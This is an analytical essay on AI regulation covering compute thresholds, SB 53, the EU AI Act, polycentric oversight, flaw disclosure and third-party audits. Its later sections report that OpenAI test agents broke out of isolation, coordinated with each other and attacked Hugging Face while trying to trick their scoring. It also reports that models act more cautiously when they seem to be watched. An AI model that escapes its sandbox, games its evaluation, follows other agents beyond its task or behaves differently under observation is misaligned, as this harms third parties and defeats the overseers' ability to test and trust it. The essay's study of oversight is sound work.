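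On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the figure to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish and notes that some of these models advanced the frontier. California's governor had signed SB 53 in September 2025, so within about fourteen months the law's 10^26 threshold was missing some of the models that legislators had designed it to cover.

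The disclosure fits the sixfold estimate but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more.

### Should the line go up or down?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that this is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argues the costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge.

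Part of this dispute is about what the threshold is for. If a law is meant to cover whichever models are the most advanced, its threshold should rise as the leading companies train with more computing. If it is meant to cover a fixed danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, its threshold should fall as that ability takes less computing to achieve. A single number can't serve both purposes for long. If legislators stated the threshold's purpose in the statute, later reviewers would at least know which way to move it.

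### What counts as training, and what else a law could measure

Developers generally train a model further after the first and usually largest run, so that it can follow instructions, write code or solve problems. SB 53 counts the computing used in both the original run and later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The preamble to the AI Act also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which is later training that rewards a model for good answers, so the company did not get below 10^26 by leaving that out.

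Neither law counts the computing that a model uses to answer questions after release, although many models do better on hard problems when they can work for longer. The laws' thresholds are also hard to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model benefits from the computing used to create the large one, which is why Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate. If a law counted only the small model's own training, a developer could stay below the threshold with a model whose abilities had taken far more computing to create.

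Laws can also use other measures:

| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | The same ability needs less of it every year |
| Revenue | Accountants already calculate it | A new company or a free model can be dangerous without earning anything |
| Capability tests | They are closest to the actual danger | They come after training, and testers miss abilities |
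| Designation by a regulator | Officials can weigh several facts together | Companies can't be sure of their status in advance, and may go to court |

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", but its provider can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. This approach is sensible because compute is an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but a poor test of danger on its own.

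### SB 53 as a law for gathering evidence

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, which the National Law Review describes as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

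Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law does not prescribe how developers should manage these risks, and it sets no particular standard for the disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

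SB 53 is light regulation, partly on purpose. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to a version of Collingridge's dilemma, because it produces evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks since SB 53.

The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review definitions such as "frontier model" every year and recommend whether to change them. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the review should keep the definitions in line with federal and international usage. On paper this meets both of McCray and colleagues' conditions, since the state has committed to a review and collects evidence for it. It also separates the department's assessment from the legislature's decision, as all five successful programmes in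 their study did.

But the department can only recommend changes. If it proposed a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature agreed that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At the central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen sixfold again by then. The Commission's delegated power is better suited to a threshold that goes out of date this fast.

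SB 53 did badly in its first serious test, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the break-in serious enough to meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

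McCandlish blames the 10^26 computing threshold for the omission, but a lower threshold might not have been enough. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody could fall outside the definition, however much computing went into the model.

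This is a serious flaw in a law meant to gather evidence. Aviation investigators learn a great deal from near misses, which are more common than crashes and kill no one. California will learn little from near misses if developers don't have to report them. Developers' freedom in writing their frameworks causes a similar problem, because one company's results may be hard to compare with another's.

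### The companies' own thresholds

Frontier developers had adaptive rules of their own before SB 53. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that some developers publish safety frameworks that name certain capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, a developer might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without it, and compare how often each group succeeds. If a model reaches the threshold set in the framework, the developer has committed to stronger safeguards before it trains or releases the model further.

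These thresholds are tied more directly to the danger than a compute threshold is, and a company can revise them in weeks. But the same company writes the rule, runs the test, judges the result and can change the rule afterwards.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which is met if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, it relied on expectation. Because an expectation is enough to trigger it, the rule is a rare example of anticipatory governance that has consequences.

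It also leaves a lot to judgement. A regulator could try to detect such an acceleration from public benchmark scores, and Ho and colleagues tested a similar approach on simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation, and it would be a poor automatic trigger for expensive legal duties.

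Companies have better evidence, but outsiders have trouble checking it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations and monitoring. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model Anthropic released that month, Mowshowitz thought that the company had assigned the model the right safety level, but that its process for making such decisions "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later model.

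The companies are now proposing more things to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each laboratory set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their skill at science and coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three candidates: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power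 between uses.

SB 53 gives private thresholds some legal force. A large developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each penalty is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue line. The duty to justify changes may matter more, because a company that weakened a threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed it would have to publicly explain why.

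### Stability, lobbying and loosening

Critics of adaptive rules usually complain that companies can't plan around them. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would rather live with a badly designed rule than one that keeps changing. Regulators also have reasons to prefer stable rules. Officials told the researchers that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, and a rule is hard to enforce strictly when everyone knows it may soon be softened.

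However, companies can plan for changes they can see coming. A statute could lower its compute threshold by a set amount every January unless the regulator publishes evidence for a different figure. Developers would then have a better idea of the threshold two years ahead than they do when a legislature might rush through a new law after an accident. A fixed threshold also provides less stability than it appears to, because the models it covers keep changing.

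The harder problem is that small firms could end up above a falling compute threshold without having changed anything. Exempting companies with low revenue would protect them, but a small company may be able to build a dangerous model because compute has become cheap. Lawmakers could instead give such firms only the cheapest duties, such as testing for a few dangerous abilities.

Regular revision also gives lobbyists repeated chances to influence the rules. In October 2026, a confidential proposal that Anthropic had drafted for Congress became public. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the proposal would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)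 quotes Sacks's warning that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". McCandlish answers that a 10^25 threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its efficient training keeps many of its models under the current threshold. Both arguments are plausible, and outsiders can't tell which is right while companies keep their training figures secret.

Campaigners often can't afford to argue the same point every year, as well-funded companies can. McCray and colleagues suggest this is one reason public-interest groups have not demanded more reviews. Having independent scientists assess the evidence first would help, because lobbyists would then have to argue against a published finding, though they could still try to influence the final decision.

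Flexible rules can become weaker as well as stronger. Reviews of American air pollution limits led to both stricter and looser limits, and relaxing a rule can be right, as it was when the NIH eased its precautions on recombinant DNA after years without accidents. Ordinary statutes can be loosened too, as the Digital Omnibus showed. But a legislature has to loosen a statute in public, with a vote, while an agency with delegated power can loosen a rule in a technical notice that few people read.

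Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten it. For example, they might let a regulator lower a compute threshold immediately for a limited period, but require an independent review and a vote before the regulator could raise one. This makes the most sense where the harm would be permanent, because a regulator can later relax a rule that proves too strict.

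## How does oversight shared among many bodies work?

An adaptive rule is useful only if somebody notices that it needs to change. A single regulator has a limited number of inspectors, and they mostly see what developers show them. Much of the theory about how several overseers might work together comes from research on fisheries, forests and irrigation canals.

### Ostrom's case for many centres

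Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied shared resources that people can easily overuse. She found many communities that had written and enforced good rules themselves, although the standard view was that users would ruin such a resource unless an outside authority controlled them.

In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) describes governance as polycentric only when its many decision-making centres are formally independent but take one another into account. These centres may compete, make agreements or send disputes to a shared authority.

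People close to a problem often know things that a central office doesn't. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* describes how engineers for the Asian Development Bank recommended a very large loan for a dam to irrigate Nepal's Chitwan valley. They had overlooked 85 farmer-run irrigation systems in the valley, where most farmers already grew three crops a year.

When oversight is shared, separate authorities can also try different rules at the same time and copy whatever works. This helps because even experts find it hard to predict what a rule will do, which is why Ostrom treats every policy as an experiment. Limiting who may fish, for instance, leaves fewer people who might break the rules but also fewer to catch those who do.

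Multiple authorities also provide backup. Suppose a new fishing rule has a 10% chance of failing. If one agency sets the rule for a whole coast, there is a 10% chance that it fails everywhere. If three independent authorities each write a rule for their own stretch, the chance that all three fail is 10% × 10% × 10%, or one in 1,000.

The average amount of failure stays the same, however, because each stretch still faces a 10% risk. The chance that at least one rule fails rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This trade is good only where damage stays local, and Ostrom limits the argument to systems that are "relatively separable". One failure could hurt everyone if, for example, a single lax authority let a company publish a dangerous AI model as a file that anyone can copy. Ostrom's arithmetic therefore supports having many bodies look for trouble more than it supports letting any one of them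 approve an irreversible release.

The evidence is strongest for local services and small communities. In a study of 44 groups of inshore fishers, the 33 with rules about who could fish tended to solve their problems better than the 11 without. Ostrom's colleagues never found a large American police department that served residents better than smaller departments in the same metropolitan area. But Ostrom could not identify any particular rule that reliably improved results. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, warn that people often assume polycentric governance is effective and point to critical gaps in the research.

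Fishers can also see each other's boats and report a cheat over a shortwave radio channel that everyone hears. AI's overseers lack this advantage, because few people outside a frontier developer can see how it trains a model. Ostrom thought small groups also needed larger authorities to restrain local tyrants, deal with people who don't contribute, and pay for scientific research.

### A cycle for learning from each other

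Having many experiments helps only if people compare the results. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who study regulation, call their method for doing this "experimentalist" governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it as a cycle with four steps:

1. Central and local bodies, with outside groups, agree on provisional goals and on how to measure progress.
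2. Local bodies pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results regularly, and their peers compare them with the results of other methods.
4. Everyone revises the goals, the measures and the procedures in light of the comparison.

If several countries want to stop hiring software from discriminating, one might require outside audits, and another might make employers publish the share of each group they interview. After a year, officials from these two countries could examine why the gap between groups narrowed faster in one of them. They might also find that employers have learned to improve the published figure without hiring more fairly, in which case the measure has to change.

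Peer review is weak if participants can ignore it or submit flattering data. In an earlier paper, *New Architecture of Experimentalist Governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin argue that it needs a "penalty default" behind it, a rule so unattractive that participants would rather cooperate than have it imposed. In the Florence Electricity Forum, for example, regulators and companies worked out rules for Europe's electricity market. When talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to use its powers under competition law, which could have left the companies worse off than a compromise.

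Even this kind of shared oversight therefore depends on a central body with real power. It can also be hard to start, because there may be too many participants to agree on a goal, or one powerful participant may block it. AI also changes quickly, so officials who compare results once a year will often be discussing models that developers have already replaced.

### Four jobs

Overseeing a technology involves noticing a problem, confirming it, publicizing it, and forcing a fix. Different bodies can do these jobs, and a Dutch scandal shows what happens when those bodies don't work together.

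Dutch tax officials used a self-learning computer model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and it treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. In 2017 the national ombudsman investigated complaints from a group of parents, found that officials had treated them unfairly and recommended compensation, but could not order it. Journalists and members of parliament then publicized the case. In 2020 the data protection authority found the use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021, and the regulator fined the tax authority later that year.

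Harsh benefit rules caused much of the harm, so better oversight of the model would not have prevented all of it. But the ombudsman had verified part of the problem more than three years before the government fell, and lacked the power to compel action.

For AI in general, the jobs divide roughly like this:

| Job | Who can do it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Users, researchers, journalists, insiders | Users see only their own cases, and insiders may risk their careers |
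| Verifying | Government AI institutes, agencies, outside researchers | They often need access that only the developer can give |
| Spreading the news | Journalists, agencies, incident databases | Details of a dangerous flaw can help people exploit it |
| Compelling a fix | Agencies and courts | An agency needs a legal power that fits, and a court needs somebody to bring a case |

Two older industries have connected these jobs unusually well.

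### How a software flaw gets fixed

Software companies provide the fixes for security flaws in their products, but they have "no monopoly" on finding them, as CERT/CC puts it. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such flaws since 1988. The usual process is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which CERT/CC's *CVD in a nutshell* divides into six steps. A famous flaw from 2021 shows how they work:

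1. **Discovery.** An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found that attackers could take over servers through Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record events.
2. **Private notice.** On 24 November the engineer told the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j.
3. **Validation.** The volunteers confirmed the flaw and judged how urgent it was. It also received a shared identifier, CVE-2021-44228, so that everyone could be sure they were discussing the same flaw.
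4. **Patch.** The volunteers wrote and tested a fix.
5. **Publication.** In December they announced the flaw and the fix together.
6. **Deployment.** Every organisation that used Log4j then had to install the new version.

Attackers were exploiting the flaw before the first fix came out, and that fix was incomplete, which led to a second identifier and another patch. CERT/CC acknowledges that the steps sometimes repeat or happen out of order. Still, the system handles a large volume of flaws, and its public list gained about 40,000 identifiers in 2024.

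The threat of publication pushes a company to act on a private report of a security flaw. People who find flaws commonly set a deadline, such as the 90 days that Google's Project Zero team allows, and then publish a description whether or not a fix exists. A company without a fix by then would face attackers who had read the description. This threat is a kind of penalty default, and finders can create it without a regulator's help.

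### How pilots report their own mistakes

Pilots and air traffic controllers often discover dangers by getting something wrong, so they need a reason to admit their mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it.

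The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, and the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the scheme.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report. Specialists read it, may call the pilot with questions, and remove anything that identifies the people involved. They add the report to a public database, and if it reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide for flight instructors, explains that the FAA will not use these reports against the people who file them, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally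 and reported it within ten days can normally still avoid a fine or suspension.

According to *CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's reporting scheme, people file more than 10,000 reports a month and have filed over 2.3 million in total. The reports include near misses, which California's AI law SB 53 largely leaves out. Because reporting is voluntary, the numbers don't show how common each danger is. NASA cannot compel a fix, so the scheme depends on a regulator that can.

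### What AI is missing

Copying these systems for AI would be difficult, partly because people disagree about what counts as a flaw. No one at Apache disputed that letting strangers take over servers was a flaw, but one person may consider a chatbot's answer about medicines dangerous while another finds it helpful. The chatbot may also answer the same question differently the next time. Developers and researchers have no widely used equivalent of the CVE number for such problems.

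It is also less clear whom to notify. In 2023 researchers used openly available models to develop strings of characters that defeated the models' safeguards, and some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. Warning a single company would have left the others exposed.

Even a clear flaw may not have a lasting fix. In July 2023 another group found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it produce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The group told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later, following the custom in software security. OpenAI could block that request, but the memorised text remained in the model, and a different method might extract it. A developer that has released a model for download also can't make everyone who has a copy install a corrected version.

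Researchers have weaker legal protection than pilots. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. That policy is about security, so someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may be less sure of protection. It also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who bypass AI safeguards to study problems such as bias.

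### Counting incidents from the news

Most AI incident records start with journalists because there is no trusted place to report incidents. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that opened to the public in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, which is 56% more than in 2023 but fewer than the number of aviation reports NASA now receives on an average day.

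The comparison is rough because pilots report minor slips that no newspaper would cover, but those reports are also why aviation's records are so useful. An AI developer's staff may see many near misses before one becomes a news story, and most of these never reach an outside database.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which started in November 2023, relies on news reports. Perset and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness, and it makes the monitor's trends hard to interpret. If journalists covered 2% of incidents one year and 4% the next, the count would double even if AI had become no more dangerous. A sudden cluster of similar stories may still be a useful warning, but policymakers should not treat the totals as a measure of how much harm AI causes.

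The OECD has also defined "incidents", in which AI causes harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could, which helps with the missing definitions. If national authorities used the same terms and reporting form, an official in one country could search for problems already reported in other countries.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In March 2025, more than thirty researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed adapting the system for reporting software flaws to general-purpose AI. They wanted a standard form for flaw reports so that developers could reproduce and rank the problems. Companies would accept reports about many kinds of harm, not only security problems, and promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. A shared coordinator would pass each report to every developer whose models might be affected.

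The coordinator is probably the most valuable part, since one trick can work on several companies' products. Legal protection is harder to design. A criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research, so the protection has to depend on conduct, such as stopping once the flaw is clear, reporting it privately and not sharing dangerous output. Companies could promise this protection today without a new law, but they could easily withdraw their own promises, and a voluntary system has little effect on a company that doesn't join.

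Disclosure deadlines also need rethinking. Threatening to publish a flaw after 90 days makes sense if the company can fix it in that time, but if no complete fix exists, publication may mainly help attackers. For the most dangerous flaws, the finder could instead send the report to a regulator when the deadline passes.

### The EU's layers

The AI Act divides oversight among several bodies. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with them. The Act also provides for a scientific panel. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the EU appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026.

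The panel of experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require changes. National authorities can ask the panel for help with their own cases. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which gives it a source of information besides the press.

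In principle, this arrangement would have helped the Dutch ombudsman, because the people who notice a danger can directly alert people who can compel a fix. But an alert does not oblige the Commission to act. The experts also have to go through the Commission to get a developer's internal documents, so if it refuses or delays, the whole panel has to go without them or wait. It is too early to say how well the system works in practice.

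### When do more overseers help?

If five overseers work independently and each has a 30% chance of catching a problem, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so there is about an 83% chance that at least one will catch it.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that all five are blind for the same reason, for instance because the developer controls what they can see. They can catch the problem only in the other 60% of cases, and 0.6 × 83% is about 50%. In general, for *n* overseers who each catch a problem with probability *p* when they can see it, and a probability *c* that none of them can, the chance that somebody catches it is

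(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| Overseers | Chance of shared blindness | Chance that someone catches the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 0% | 83% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 58% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |

Doubling the number of overseers from five to ten adds 8 percentage points, while halving the chance of shared blindness adds 17. If that chance stays at 40%, adding overseers cannot raise the figure above 60%. A government with money for one improvement should usually spend it on better or more varied access rather than a sixth overseer. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI, but this conclusion holds for a wide range of values.

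Oversight bodies can all miss the same problem because a developer refuses to open its files, but also for less obvious reasons, such as relying on the developer's own models. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and, Stan notes, a model from the same family as those agents. The investigators could therefore have missed anything that this family of models tends to miss. Journalists, users and insiders are valuable partly because they learn about problems in other ways.

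More overseers also raise more false alarms. If each of the five wrongly objects to 5% of harmless products, independently of the others, at least one will object to about 23%. Somebody has to check every objection, and that can become the bottleneck. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving a flood of worthless ones that were easy to write with AI but still took an expert's time to check.

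### Who answers to whom?

When several bodies share oversight, it can be hard to tell which is responsible for a failure. The legal scholar Julia Black, in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, calls this the problem of "many hands". If one body writes a rule and another enforces it, it is hard to blame either one for what the other did.

Suppose a health chatbot built on an American company's model gives dangerous advice in Spain. The AI Office supervises the model, a Spanish authority supervises the product, and the scientific panel might have raised an alert. Black describes three ways to assign responsibility. One lead regulator could answer for all the bodies, each body could answer for the whole system, or each could answer only for its own part. Under the third, which seems the fairest, every body might do its job adequately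 and still miss a danger that is outside all of their parts.

Sabel and Zeitlin reply that the usual form of accountability, in which a superior checks whether a subordinate followed instructions, fails when nobody knows in advance what the right instructions are. A regulator should instead have to explain its choices to peers who know enough to judge them. This suits a fast-changing technology, and other regulators would probably ask the Spanish authority better questions than most politicians could. But peers may judge each other too leniently, and a patient who followed the chatbot's advice takes no part in their meetings.

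Colin Scott, another scholar of regulation, thinks instead that regulators in fragmented systems have "too little power and too much accountability", since they depend on many other organisations and have to justify themselves to all of them. Overlap can also protect the public. Privately run prisons in Britain, for example, have had a government controller on site as well as inspectors, an ombudsman and the courts. If the controller became too friendly with the prison's director, one of the others would probably notice.

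Scott's point is a good reason not to add more layers of review to an understaffed agency. It doesn't fully answer Black, because a regulator can constantly explain itself to others and still not be the one responsible for a particular failure.

EU competition law offers a practical but partial way to coordinate many authorities. National authorities apply the same European rules, but each must notify the Commission when it opens a case, and the Commission can take over cases that affect much of the EU. A similar rule for AI could assign every report of a serious flaw to a named lead authority, with a deadline for deciding what to do. Other bodies could still investigate and publish their findings, in case the lead authority itself had missed the problem.

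## Can outside assessors check frontier developers?

Many bodies that share oversight of AI rely on information that developers choose to release. Third-party assessors can check this information, but the developer often selects and pays them and decides what they may see. The best experiment on whether this arrangement matters involved factory pollution in India.

### Auditors who worked for the polluter

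In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure its air and water pollution. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

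The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, had audits under new rules:

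- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, which was enough to pay for the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

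The researchers also back-checked some factories that had kept the old system, where 29% of the reports falsely put pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

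J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the factories then cut their emissions by 28%, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most if auditors reported their emissions accurately. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Factories still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed, and software chooses the auditor.

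Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they can't tell which one mattered most. They think the changes depended on each other. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and an auditor who faced back-checks would still want to please a client who might hire them again. The researchers also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries.

### What carries over to AI

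Of the problems seen in Gujarat, the conflict of interest applies most directly to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would work much like Gujarat's common fund.

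Back-checks would be harder to copy because there are so few frontier developers. If officials repeat a random 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance that at least one is checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI assessor who writes three misleading reports would face only a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). A regulator would have to recheck most AI assessments to reach 89%. Random assignment also achieves little if only two or three organisations can do the work, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year.

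Auditing skills are scarce too. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. The people who qualify are mostly those frontier developers want to hire.

Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but AI has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, points out that evaluators still struggle to build tests that measure what they want to measure. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that people disagree about what the main risks are. If two AI assessors disagree, one may be too lenient, or they may have run different tests.

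Gujarat's factories knew in advance when the auditor would visit and could run more cleanly that day. AI assessors face a related problem. In August 2026 the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

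Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when nothing suggests it is being tested, much like an unannounced visit. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Assessors probably need both sampling and deliberate tests, since a rare but dangerous ability may never appear in ordinary use.

### Who found out what about the Hugging Face attack

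The most thoroughly documented AI case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known software flaws. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its platform. It published a technical account later that month.

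OpenAI had the records that Hugging Face lacked, including the agents' written reasoning. It published its own findings on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the findings showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. In the report, OpenAI promises tighter security for research systems, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents.

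The outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. The inquiry found instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could trick the scoring system. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. A company that relied on Fortune's explanation might have hidden its answers better and left the broken tasks in place.

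The inquiry also found that the agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. They joined in anyway, partly because of a general tendency to help other agents. Establishing this required access to the agents' reasoning, which neither Hugging Face nor a journalist could have obtained without OpenAI's help.

### An inquiry on the developer's terms

OpenAI invited the investigators voluntarily. They planned to spend two days at its offices, but after they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. They spent six days there in total and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

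Before the inquiry, METR had described what investigators would need after an incident of this kind. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the list, which makes a useful comparison with what the investigators got:

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two models, but not the one responsible for about 95% of the agents |
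| Complete records, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 agent transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the relevant message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model after the incident and that even its own researchers could not use it. The restriction may have been sensible, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do something similar again.

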